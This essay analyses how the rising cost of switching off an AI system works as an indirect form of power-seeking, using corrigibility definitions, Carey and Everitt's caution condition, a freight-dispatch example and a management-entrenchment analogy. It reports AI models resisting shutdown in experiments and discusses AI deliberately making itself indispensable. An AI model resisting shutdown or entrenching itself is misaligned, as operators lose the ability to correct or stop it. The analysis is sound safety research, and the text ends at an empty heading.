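# Raising the cost of shutdown as an indirect form of power-seeking by AI systems

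## What it costs to switch off an AI system

The cost of shutdown is what the operator of an AI system, meaning the person or organisation that runs it and may switch it off, would lose by switching it off. If that cost grows large enough, a system can become hard to remove even though its off-switch works and it does nothing to resist. Most research on shutdown deals with systems that do resist, by disabling the off-switch or deceiving the people who might press it. Suppose two systems have identical off-switches, each of which stops the software at once, but one operator could have a replacement working by the next day and the other would go bankrupt looking for one. If both receive a warning serious enough for the first operator to switch its system off, the second may well leave its system running.

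The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off, including speed, the capacity for self-defence and dependence. It argues that removing a system that other things depend on damages those things, which gives anyone who values them a reason to oppose the removal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. People disagree about whether the AI system has thereby gained power, and part of the disagreement is about definitions.

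### Power-seeking, corrigibility and shutdown cost

The usual definition of power-seeking comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he uses "misaligned power-seeking" for active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. He suggests treating power as the number of options an agent has. His example is an AI that controls an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. This is harmful and unintended, but it is not power-seeking. It would be if the system hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted human efforts to remove its influence over the grid. Because the definition requires active efforts, it excludes a system that becomes irreplaceable without making any.

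Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without undermining them. The computer scientist Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard account in 2015, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates its four parts. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later set the narrower task, also reported by Thorstad, of designing agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) gives a shorter definition of corrigible goals as those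 that allow changes requested through designated channels.

None of these definitions mentions the cost of a shutdown. A system that would bankrupt its operator by stopping can still meet Hudson's definition, and Thornley's too, provided it did not make itself expensive in order to avoid being shut down. The four-part account is less clear because it refers to the programmers' "ability" to shut the system down, and people can reasonably disagree about whether someone who cannot afford to do something is able to do it. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an agent that obeys every shutdown instruction can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They add a further condition, called caution, to rule this out.

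Shutdown cost, written k, is what the operator loses by switching the system off now, apart from any harm this prevents. The exclusion matters, because the operator has to weigh the harm against the cost, and a figure that already mixed the two would be of no use for that. The cost has two parts. Let W be how well off the operator is with the system running, S how well off it would be after a shutdown, and N how well off it would have been had it never adopted the system. Then

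k = W − S = (W − N) + (N − S).

The first bracket is the value delivered, which is how much better off the operator is with the system than if it had never adopted it. The second is dependence, which is how much worse off the operator is after a shutdown than if it had never adopted the system. If a system is useful but creates no dependence, its shutdown cost equals the value delivered, and shutting it down returns the operator to where it would have been without the system. Dependence can be negative if the system leaves something of lasting use, such as a well-ordered archive.

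### Where dependence comes from

According to *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on resources that A controls and shrinks as B's alternatives improve. In this theory, A's power does not depend on what A intends. The paper applies the theory to AI assistants with long memories. A user who cannot move the accumulated history to another provider loses it by leaving.

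Knowledge that only the system holds is one source of dependence, and software teams already report it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software developers, describes "comprehension debt", in which coding agents produce working code faster than developers can understand it and teams accept it because it runs. One developer explained that when a bug appears, people cannot understand the code, so they give the bug to the AI and then run their standard tests on whatever it changes. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) similarly warns that developers who no longer understand their systems may come to rely on AI for decisions they cannot evaluate. Both works rely on practitioners' accounts, and neither estimates how hard it would be to replace the AI. It might be fairly easy, since a rival coding agent can read the same code. These teams depend on having some AI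 system, which is a weaker dependence than needing their current one, because they still have alternatives in Emerson's sense.

Data formats can tie an operator more tightly to one system. Many search tools use an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers (a vector) so that documents with similar meanings get similar vectors. Only the model that produced the vectors can search them properly. Even two versions of one model give incompatible results, according to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026). Anyone who replaces the model must therefore run every document through the new one. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of reusing the old vectors on 27 pairs of models. They found that these methods postpone the work without reducing it, because every document must still be encoded before the migration can finish.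 On a typical upgrade, the best technique for translating between the old and new vectors found 64% as many relevant documents as the new model did, while the old model found 94.7% as many.

This may not create much dependence. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* gives OpenAI's prices for encoding as $0.02 to $0.13 per million tokens (word fragments). At those rates, encoding a hundred million documents of 500 tokens each again would cost roughly $1,000 to $6,500, although it may take days. The cost is low because the original documents survive in a form that people and other programs can read, and an operator that had kept only the encoded versions would be much worse off.

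An AI system is also harder to switch off when other systems are built on top of it. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes embeddings that feed other models, whose owners must retrain them whenever the engineers introduce a new version. To avoid this, the engineers trained a conversion from the new vectors to the old form, and in their tests it worked with no loss of performance. However, one team controlled both the old and new versions. The translations that Zhao and colleagues tested beat the old model only when both models came from the same family, and then by a negligible margin. A team that plans for replacement can therefore avoid much of this dependence, but such a conversion may not be available to a team moving to an unrelated product.

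People could plausibly come to depend on an AI system because their own skills lapse when it does the work, but the medical evidence for this is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct clinical evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, the share of unassisted examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared three months on either side of the change and did not randomise anyone, so a shift in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which doctors used such a tool and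 then gave it up. The six experienced endoscopists in the trial found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and in 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. The two studies used different measures, and the margins of error around their estimates overlap.

Users' attachment is the least tangible obstacle to switching off an AI system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes people who consulted it compulsively, across 40 to more than 300 exchanges, on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. They showed distress when it was unavailable. This description is based on 3,850 conversations that already showed moderate or severe reliance, so it doesn't measure how common such users are. Their distress makes shutdown harder for the operator if they protest or leave, as OpenAI learned when it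 retired GPT-4o.

### Three ways the cost can rise

A rise in shutdown cost can have quite different histories, and much of the disagreement about power-seeking concerns which of them matter.

An AI system might make its own shutdown more disruptive in order to survive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a prediction by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that especially savvy agents will "enmesh themselves in essential functions" such as power grids, financial systems or users' personal lives, and so reduce people's ability to deactivate them. A later essay by Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true of such an agent. It must make plans and consider ones that involve seeking power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. Seeking power must also be its best option overall, given the chance of failure and what it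 would have to do along the way. Entrenchment is slow, so it would appeal only to a system with a long horizon. But it carries little risk for the system, because the steps towards it look like good service and a failed attempt may not be penalised.

The cost can also rise as a by-product of the system's work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes AI systems that help to build a company or a piece of infrastructure that grows so complicated that only AI can run it. The paper calls this behaviour "selfish", but it defines selfishness by its effect, as traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The term therefore covers both planned and unplanned cases, and the paper adds that such a system may not even be aware of what a human is.

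People can also raise the cost of shutdown themselves by coming to rely on a system, and the AI may have contributed only by doing its work well. The same overview describes people gradually handing over one function after another for convenience and losing the know-how to take them back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to many small decisions to delegate, each of which makes acting without AI slightly harder. Developers competing for market share also have an incentive to make their systems hard to do without, as *Can't we just unplug it?* points out.

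The coding agents, search indexes and colonoscopy tools described above became harder to switch off either as a by-product or because people relied on them. None of them planned its own entrenchment.

### A freight company's dispatch AI

Suppose a freight company earns 10 million dollars a year when its own dispatchers assign trucks to routes, and 12 million when an AI system does it. At first, the dispatchers are still on hand and the records are still in ordinary files, so switching the AI off would return earnings to 10 million. Then the dispatchers leave, and the records are converted to the AI's own format. Switching the AI off would now reduce earnings to 4 million dollars a year, because inexperienced people would be assigning trucks from records they cannot read.

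| Millions of dollars a year | At first | After the dispatchers leave and the records move |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings with the AI (W) | 12 | 12 |
| Earnings had it never adopted the AI (N) | 10 | 10 |
| Earnings after switching off (S) | 10 | 4 |
| Value delivered (W − N) | 2 | 2 |
| Dependence (N − S) | 0 | 6 |
| Shutdown cost (k) | 2 | 8 |

The company now receives a warning that the AI may be doing harm. The expected harm of continuing, in the same units, is h, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The company switches the AI off when h exceeds k, so the probability q that the system keeps running after the warning is k/10. As k rises from 2 to 8, q rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Warnings with h between 2 and 8 would once have led the company to switch the AI off, but no longer do. The AI is no better at dispatching than it was, and the company still earns 12 with it, so the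 whole increase in q comes from the company's dependence on the AI.

These results only illustrate the idea, using made-up numbers. They also assume that the manager estimates the harm correctly and compares it with the money at stake, and real managers may do neither. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers controllers who recognize that they should take a system offline but will not do it, and it lists political and psychological dependence alongside economic and operational dependence. A manager who has staked their reputation on the dispatch AI may be slow to admit that it has a problem, which would raise q above 0.8 without changing k.

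The values of k and q also don't depend on who decided to move the records into the AI's own format, or why. The AI might have moved them because it calculated that this would make it harder to replace, or because the format made route planning faster. A manager might have ordered the move to save on storage. In all three cases, k is 8 and q is 0.8.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what has happened to the company. One view is that its off-switch has become weaker and the AI has gained power, whatever anyone intended. Another is that the AI has gained power in the sense that matters only if it interfered with its operator's decision. A third is that the operator is responsible for preventing the dependence, much as *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to the people they serve to keep essential services running while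 an AI system is interrupted. People who hold these views disagree about whether high replacement costs really do keep AI systems running, whether training could produce such costs without anyone or anything intending it, and whether formal measures of power and control reflect the change from 2 to 8.

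## The view that a costly off-switch is a weaker one

On one view, the dispatch AI gained power over the freight company when the cost of shutting it down rose from 2 to 8, regardless of what caused the rise. The manager still has the switch and the right to use it, but using it now makes sense in fewer situations, and a right gives its holder little control when it is too costly to exercise. Sienicki and Sienicki raise a similar point when they ask whether people can, in practice, reverse a decision to delegate.

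Emerson's theory supports this view because it equates one party's power with the other's dependence. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* illustrate it with a student who needs a recommendation to get a job and a professor who can write one. The professor has power over the student without having done anything to obtain it. Dependence in Emerson's theory is how much one party would lose by doing without the other now. This is broader than N − S, and in the dispatch example it is the whole shutdown cost, k.

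An extreme case helps explain why someone might set motives aside. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI system the top objective of shutting itself down, with useful work as a secondary objective in case it fails to do so. Such a system has no reason to entrench itself. Yet the paper lists dependence among the dangers, because the system might help people with many things for a long time and then find a way to shut down. People would then have lost some control over their situation. It is less clear that the system would have gained any power, since being indispensable only gives others a reason to prevent the shutdown it is seeking.

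For most systems, the operator's loss and the system's gain are more closely linked, because an operator that cannot afford a shutdown will tolerate more harm from the system. With k at 8, the freight company tolerates any expected harm up to 8 million dollars. A town may depend just as heavily on a bridge without giving the bridge power, because a bridge cannot act on the town's tolerance. An AI system might behave differently after an update, or in a situation that its developers did not foresee, and it could then cause up to 8 million dollars in expected harm without being shut down, whether or not it ever sought that leeway.

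### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt turned the worry about indispensable systems into a formal condition. In their model, the AI system first makes a decision, which may affect both what the human sees and what a shutdown would cost. The human then either asks the system to shut down or lets it continue, and the system decides how to respond. H is the human's request and Z is whether the system goes on running, with 0 meaning "shut down" in both cases. U is how well things turn out for the human, measured from a neutral level of 0 that whoever applies the model has to choose. U₀ is what U would be if the system shut down at its second decision, given everything it had already done.

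The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time that a person spends talking to it. It could respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or it could steer the conversation so that the request never comes. Carey and Everitt exclude the new window by requiring obedience:

P(Z = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The notation do(H = 0) means that someone sets the human's request to "shut down" from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have asked. An obedient system therefore stops even on requests that would never normally come up.

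To exclude the steering, they require vigilance. Let o be everything the human has observed when deciding. The human is vigilant if they ask for a shutdown whenever they would do better, on average, with the system off:

if E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o], then H = 0.

A vigilant human may also ask for a shutdown more often than necessary. Carey and Everitt require the system to ensure, with probability 1, that the human is vigilant, so it cannot hide or distort information that would lead the human to stop it.

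These conditions still let a system avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Vigilance depends only on how the futures with and without the system compare from the moment of the request onwards, and the system makes its first decision before then. If that decision lowered U₀, even a perfectly vigilant human has less reason to ask for a shutdown and will ask less often. In the dispatch example, the company earns 12 − h if the AI continues after a warning and 4 if it stops, so a manager who leaves it running at an expected harm of 7 is being vigilant. The AI is also obedient, because it would stop at once if the manager asked.

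Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a condition they call caution:

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

A system is cautious if shutting it down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level. A system that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is called shutdown instructable. The chatbot is automatically cautious because the model sets the user's utility to exactly 0 whenever the chatbot is off. In this model, the user can be deceived or ignored but cannot become dependent on the chatbot.

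None of these formulas refers to what the system was trying to do. Carey and Everitt contrast them with the older account of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, which is partly about intentions because it forbids *attempts* to manipulate or deceive. Carey and Everitt see an advantage in defining their own property by behaviour and its consequences, because people can then test for it without looking inside the system or assuming that it maximises anything. Their definition is an important precedent for the view that dependence is power whatever its cause.

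Methods designed to make AI systems accept shutdown do not generally make them cautious. One of the best known, utility indifference, gives an agent a compensating reward when a human tells it to shut down, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the instruction. Carey and Everitt prove that this can yield a slightly weaker form of shutdown instructability, in which the system only has to obey the requests that actually arise, but their proof assumes that every policy available to the agent is already cautious.

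### How the three conditions protect the human

The proof that a shutdown-instructable system benefits the human is short, and it makes clear which condition does what. Let A be the set of observations after which the human expects to do worse with the system running than with it off. The human's expected utility is an average over everything they might observe, which Carey and Everitt split into two parts:

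E[U] = Σ (o in A) P(o) E[U | o] + Σ (o not in A) P(o) E[U | o].

Take the observations in A. Because the human is vigilant, they ask for a shutdown, and because the system is obedient, it shuts down. What the human gets is therefore what a shutdown gives them, and E[U | o] equals E[U₀ | o]. For the observations outside A, the human expects to do at least as well with the system running, by the definition of A, so E[U | o] is at least E[U₀ | o]. The human makes these observations before any shutdown, which means that forcing a shutdown would not change how likely each of them is. Adding the two parts together gives

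E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

Obedience and vigilance give the first inequality, so they guarantee only that the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down. If the system has made shutdown disastrous, the outcome can satisfy this guarantee and still be disastrous. Of the conditions, only caution limits how bad shutdown can be.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, points out that the guarantee holds in only one direction, so a system can fail the conditions and still leave people better off. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent in a one-round model. Some corrigible policies have a negative expected value for the human, and some beneficial policies are not corrigible.

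The dispatch AI illustrates both points. Suppose the neutral level is the 10 million dollars a year that the company would have earned without the AI. At k = 2, switching the AI off leaves the company with exactly that amount, so caution just holds. At k = 8, switching it off leaves the company with 4 million, so caution fails by 6 million. With this neutral level, caution is the requirement that dependence, N − S, is not positive.

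After a warning, the company earns 10.2 on average when k is 2, which is 0.2 above the neutral level, as the proof guarantees. When k is 8, the average is 7.2, or 2.8 below the neutral level, so the company fails the test of caution and loses its guarantee, even though the AI is still obedient and the manager still vigilant. But warnings may be rare. The company earns 12 in a year without one, so even when k is 8, adopting the AI leaves it better off on average as long as the chance of a warning is below about 42%.

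### What the switch is worth

The same example gives a value for the off-switch itself. Without a switch, the company has to bear the expected harm h. With one, it can pay k instead. The switch therefore saves it h − k when h is greater than k and nothing when it is not. With h spread evenly between 0 and 10, as before, the average saving is

E[max(0, h − k)] = ∫ from k to 10 of (h − k)/10 dh = (10 − k)²/20.

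This is the chance that the company uses the switch, (10 − k)/10, multiplied by the average saving when it does, (10 − k)/2. A rise in k reduces both.

| Shutdown cost k | Chance of using the switch after a warning (1 − q) | Average saving when used | Worth of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 |

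So when k rises from 2 to 8, the company becomes four times less likely to use its switch, but the switch loses fifteen-sixteenths of its worth, falling from $3.2 million to $0.2 million. (These figures are only illustrative.) If the AI had disabled the switch outright, the switch would have been worth nothing, and everyone would call that a gain in power for the AI. Dependence has already removed 94% of the switch's worth, and on this view it would be strange to treat the remaining 6% as the whole difference between a system that has gained power and one that hasn't.

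The first steps towards dependence reduce the switch's value to the company the most. Raising k from 2 to 3 lowers it by 0.75, while raising k from 7 to 8 lowers it by only 0.25, because by then the company would seldom use the switch anyway. An operator that judged each step separately would find each one easier to accept than the last.

One reason to be careful with this argument is that the switch's value depends only on the shutdown cost, k, which also rises when a system becomes more useful. Suppose the dispatch AI had instead improved until the company earned 18 million dollars a year, with the dispatchers still on hand and the records still in ordinary files. Switching it off would return earnings to 10 million. The shutdown cost would again be 8 million, so the AI would again be left running after 80% of warnings and the switch would again be worth 0.2 million. But caution would hold,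 and the company could expect 13.2 million after a warning instead of 7.2 million.

Emerson's view implies that the excellent AI and the entrenched one have gained equal power. Carey and Everitt's condition distinguishes the two, though Carey and Everitt accept that a system that meets it may still acquire influence by being useful. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It seems best to keep both measures. The shutdown cost k shows how much misbehaviour a system can get away with, while dependence shows whether its operator is worse off for having adopted it.

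The result should also be treated with care because it depends on how large the harms might be. If h could fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the switch would be worth 48.0 at k = 2 and 42.3 at k = 8, so it would keep 88% of its worth after the same increase in dependence. A high shutdown cost protects a system against warnings of moderate harm, but much less against a credible warning of catastrophe, unless the cost of shutdown is catastrophic too. That could be true of a system that runs a country's electricity grid, but not of one that assigns trucks to routes.

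### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Employees can also become too expensive to remove. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, modelled company managers who spend shareholders' money on things that only they can run well. Their theory applies to anyone who values their job. A secretary, they suggest, has an incentive to keep records in a way that others would find very hard to figure out. The dispatch AI's record format is similar, except that the secretary has a motive.

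In their model, an investment entrenches the manager if it is specific, meaning that the current manager can earn more from it than any replacement could, and irreversible, meaning that the company cannot get its money back by selling it. A specialised factory entrenches a manager who is unusually good at running it, if the company could sell it only at a large loss. Hiring more workers does not, because a successor can dismiss them.

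Let I be the amount invested, p the price of each unit, and B(I) the profit it yields per unit of managerial ability. B rises with I, but more and more slowly. If the current manager has ability a, the company's value before paying the manager is

V = aB(I) − pI.

A replacement has the lower ability r and inherits the investment. The replacement cannot undo it and would not want to add to it, since it is already larger than they would have chosen. Once the money is spent, the board need only consider how much more the current manager can earn from the assets than a replacement could. This gap is (a − r)B(I), and it grows with every unit invested.

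The manager's pay, f, rises with the gap, but by less than a dollar for each dollar the gap widens. Shleifer and Vishny count as pay everything the manager can extract in negotiations with the board, including company aircraft and pet projects that the board knows to be wasteful. The negotiation comes after the investment. The board may have approved the investment without being able to tell whether it was a good idea, which can be hard to judge even years later.

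If the manager owns a share β of the company, they choose I to maximise

β[aB(I) − pI] + (1 − β)f((a − r)B(I)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition, which says that at the manager's preferred level a little more investment would bring no further gain:

β[aB′(I) − p] + (1 − β)f′ · (a − r)B′(I) = 0.

Here B′ is the extra profit from one more unit of investment and f′ is the extra pay from one more dollar of gap. At the level of investment that is best for the company, aB′(I) equals p, so the first term is zero, but the second is still positive. The manager therefore keeps investing until the loss on their own shares cancels the gain in their pay.

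To see how this works, take B(I) = 2√I, a price of 1, and abilities of 2 for the manager and 1 for the replacement. Let the manager own a fifth of the company and receive an extra 25 cents for each extra dollar of gap. (The numbers are made up for illustration and do not come from Shleifer and Vishny.) B′(I) is then 1/√I. The best investment for the company satisfies 2/√I = 1, which gives I = 4. The manager's condition is

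0.2(2/√I − 1) + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1/√I = 0,

which simplifies to 0.6/√I = 0.2 and gives I = 9.

In the terms of the dispatch example, W is the company's value under the current manager, and S is its value if the board replaces the manager after the investment. N is its value if it had hired the replacement from the start. The replacement would have invested only 1.

| | Best investment for the company | Manager's choice |
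|---|---|---|
| Investment (I) | 4 | 9 |
| Value under the manager (W) | 4 | 3 |
| Value had it hired the replacement from the start (N) | 1 | 1 |
| Value after replacing the manager (S) | 0 | −3 |
| Value delivered (W − N) | 3 | 2 |
| Dependence (N − S) | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of replacing the manager (k) | 4 | 6 |

The manager has made the company worse and become harder to remove. The cost of replacing the manager is the profit gap, which rises from 4 to 6, while the company's value falls from 4 to 3. The manager's pay rises by 0.5, which leaves them 0.2 better off after the fall in the value of their shares. The other shareholders are 1.2 worse off. Shleifer and Vishny remark that managers who pursue fairly small gains can cause very large waste.

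By this stage the board is right to keep the manager. A replacement would cost it 6, and the money already invested is gone either way. The directors need not be lazy or captured, just as the vigilant manager at the freight company need not be negligent to leave the AI on. In both cases the important decision came earlier, when someone approved an investment or a change of format without counting how much it would add to the cost of a later replacement.

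Shleifer and Vishny also describe managers who earn the personal loyalty of customers and employees. The board may be right not to dismiss such a manager, who would take those relationships along. Yet the share price may jump if the manager suddenly dies, because the company then inherits many of the relationships and no longer has to pay for them. Part of the loss from replacing someone is what they take with them, and shutting down an AI system similarly means losing whatever only that system could read.

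Much of the model applies to AI systems. Records, workflows and software can be specific to one system and expensive to convert back. Operators approve such changes before they understand the consequences. Once the changes are in place, a sensible operator ignores what it has already spent on them and compares only its future options with and without the system.

The prediction of overinvestment in Shleifer and Vishny's model depends on managers wanting to keep their jobs and bargaining over their pay. If pay did not rise with the gap, f′ would be 0 and the manager in the example would invest 4, the best amount for the company. An AI system that gains nothing from being hard to replace has no such reason to overinvest. Training that rewarded systems for staying in use, or natural selection among competing systems, might take the place of this motive, but the model gives no evidence that either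 happens.

Even at the best level of investment, though, the company's dependence on its current manager is 1, not 0. This manager can put more capital to good use than a replacement could, so running the company well under this manager leaves it slightly less suited to another. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even though they also entrench the manager. An operator that adapts its business to a capable AI system should expect the same side effect, even if no one intends it.

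Sometimes the company that supplies the AI bargains over pay. If the freight company rents its dispatch AI, the supplier could at first have raised the annual fee by nearly 2 million dollars before leaving became cheaper than staying. After the change of format, it could raise the fee by nearly 8 million. The analogy with the manager is close here, but the supplier holds the power rather than the software.

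For the same reason, some of the remedies that Shleifer and Vishny discuss carry over to AI systems better than others. They suggest that a board can reduce a manager's appetite for entrenching investments by promising generous severance pay. Utility indifference is a similar idea, since it compensates an AI system for being shut down. Both work by removing the motive for entrenchment, so neither would prevent dependence that arises as a by-product. Shleifer and Vishny also discuss limiting how much a division can invest at a time, so that its manager has to show results before spending more. A limit of that kind would slow the growth of dependence whatever its cause.

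It is unclear how well the model describes real managers. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which companies lost market value when they announced acquisitions, and they argue that entrenchment would explain this. They concede that it would be extremely difficult to reject the rival explanation that managers make the investments they enjoy. This uncertainty about motive does only limited damage to the view that dependence is power, because a manager who buys railways out of love for them can become just as costly to replace as one who buys them to stay in office.

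### Work that is dangerous to interrupt

A natural objection to caution is that it would forbid useful work that can't be safely interrupted. For example, a robot might perform heart surgery on a patient who can expect to live 5 more years without the operation and 20 with it, but who will die if the robot stops halfway. The robot's shutdown cost mid-operation is 20 years of life, yet nobody would say it was entrenching itself, and a rule that barred it from operating would deprive each such patient of 15 years.

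Whether the robot passes the test depends on the neutral level. Carey and Everitt leave this open, since one can shift any utility scale to put 0 at whatever level is required. If the neutral level is the patient's prospects without surgery, the robot fails by 5 years during the operation. If it is instead the patient's situation at the moment of the warning, with the surgery under way and nobody else to finish it, stopping leaves the patient no worse off than the neutral level, and the robot passes. But the dispatch AI would pass as well, because a company whose dispatchers have gone and whose records are unreadable can count on only 4 without the AI. If the neutral level moves with the effects of a system's own work, no amount of dependence on the system will make it fail the test.

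Nayebi's version of caution instead requires that an immediate shutdown in the *starting* state have a non-negative value, and he assumes that designers will arrange this. The surgical robot would pass, because the patient is no worse off if it stops before the first incision. The dispatch AI would also pass on the day it was installed, when the dispatchers were still at their desks, and what happened to them later would not change the result. Nayebi relies on other parts of his design to prevent harmful changes after the start, including a penalty for actions that alter how well the system could pursue a range of other goals.

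Changing the neutral level therefore does little to distinguish the surgeon from the dispatcher, but averaging over time does better. Carey and Everitt's formula uses the *expected* result of a shutdown, although they describe it in words as requiring that people can "always" shut the system down without loss. Suppose one shutdown in eight would fall during the operation, and the rest are equally likely to come before it, leaving the patient with 5 years, or after it, leaving them with 20. The average is about 11 years, well above the neutral level of 5. Now suppose the dispatch AI runs for ten years and the company becomes dependent on it after the first. A shutdown at a random time would leave the company with an average of 4.6 million dollars a year, far below 10. The results differ because the patient is at risk for only a few hours, while the freight company stays dependent until it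 takes steps to change that.

However, a system whose shutdown was usually harmless but occasionally ruinous might pass a test that relies on an average. Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem. Under that stricter reading, the robot fails while the operation is under way.

A better answer may be to ask what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network can be dangerous, and that a shutdown should ideally hand control back to people responsibly. For the robot, this could mean finishing the stitch and handing over to a surgeon on standby. If the surgeon can complete the operation, a shutdown leaves the patient well above the neutral level and the robot is cautious throughout. A few minutes' notice would not help the freight company, which would need months to recruit dispatchers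 and recover its records. A cautious system can then do dangerous work only if somebody has prepared to take it over.

Such a delay carries its own risk, because a system allowed to finish safely has some say in when it stops. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises this concern about a system told to shut down quickly but instructed earlier to complete all its objectives. It might postpone the shutdown until it had achieved its other goals, possibly making major changes in the world. Someone other than the system would have to set a short notice period in advance.

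Thorstad would narrow the requirement instead. He argues that different shutdown behaviour is desirable in different circumstances, and that people worried about existential risk need agents to accept shutdown only where the agents' actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He also warns that broader requirements can make agents much less effective. His example is a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple game where an agent collects coins and can extend play from two steps to five, such an agent extends it only half the time, however many coins it forgoes. A strict rule against dependence could sacrifice similar benefits if it ruled out surgery, or a record format that made deliveries much faster, although the method in Thorstad's example is not itself a form of caution.

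Narrowing the requirement in Thorstad's way would exempt the surgical robot, but it would also exempt the dispatch AI, whose harms are in the millions of dollars. The narrower requirement also suits dependence poorly. An operator can insist on obedience at the moment of danger, but has to prevent dependence beforehand, when the operator may not yet know which systems will prove dangerous.

A harder problem for caution is that checking it requires knowing how people would fare after a shutdown, and how that compares with the neutral level, as measured by their true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had that function could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off-switch. The freight company can use its accounts instead, because its earnings are a fair measure of what it stands to lose. A hospital or a government would have to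 agree on what to count before applying the test.

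## The view that only interference by the AI counts

People who take a narrower view of power-seeking say the dispatch AI has not sought power, because the freight company's manager can still switch it off at any time. They argue that seeking power means acting in order to get it. If the AI changed the record format only to plan routes faster, it was not seeking power over its operator. On their view, a manager who weighs the options and keeps the AI running is exercising control over it, much as a homeowner who can't afford to move still decides whether to sell.

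A good argument for this view is that broader definitions count too many cases as power-seeking. If a high k were enough, the improved dispatch AI that creates no dependence would qualify, and so would every successful product. A definition based on dependence avoids that result but includes cases where the AI did nothing. For example, the company's dependence would have risen just the same if all the dispatchers had happened to retire in the same spring.

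Under the narrow view, researchers can also count how often an AI interferes with shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. The narrow view implies that an AI that had become indispensable through ordinary work should score 0% on such a test, as it would.

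### What a shutdownable agent must do

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires that an agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, that it not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. He models an agent's opportunity to affect the button as a choice between three actions. If it chooses Leave, people have "total control over the button" and press it with some probability g. Prevent lowers the probability below g, and Cause raises it above g.

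The dispatch AI meets all three requirements. It plans routes well, it stops when the manager presses the button, and after a warning it chooses Leave, both before and after the records move. But g, the chance that a manager left alone with the button will press it, falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the records move. Thornley's model compares the agent's actions with Leave at a single moment, so it does not capture a fall in g that happened earlier and for other reasons. If the AI had moved the records *in order to* lower g, it would have been trying to prevent the pressing and would have failed the second requirement, even though the records and their format would have been the same.

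There is some reason to expect AI systems to entrench themselves deliberately. Thornley proves that, under conditions that look fairly innocent, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will act to prevent it from being pressed. He also proves that agents patient enough to be useful will accept early losses to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Entrenchment fits this pattern well, since the effort comes before the protection. But these results apply to agents that care whether they are shut down, so they give no reason to suspect other agents of deliberate entrenchment.

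### Agents that will not pay to influence their shutdown

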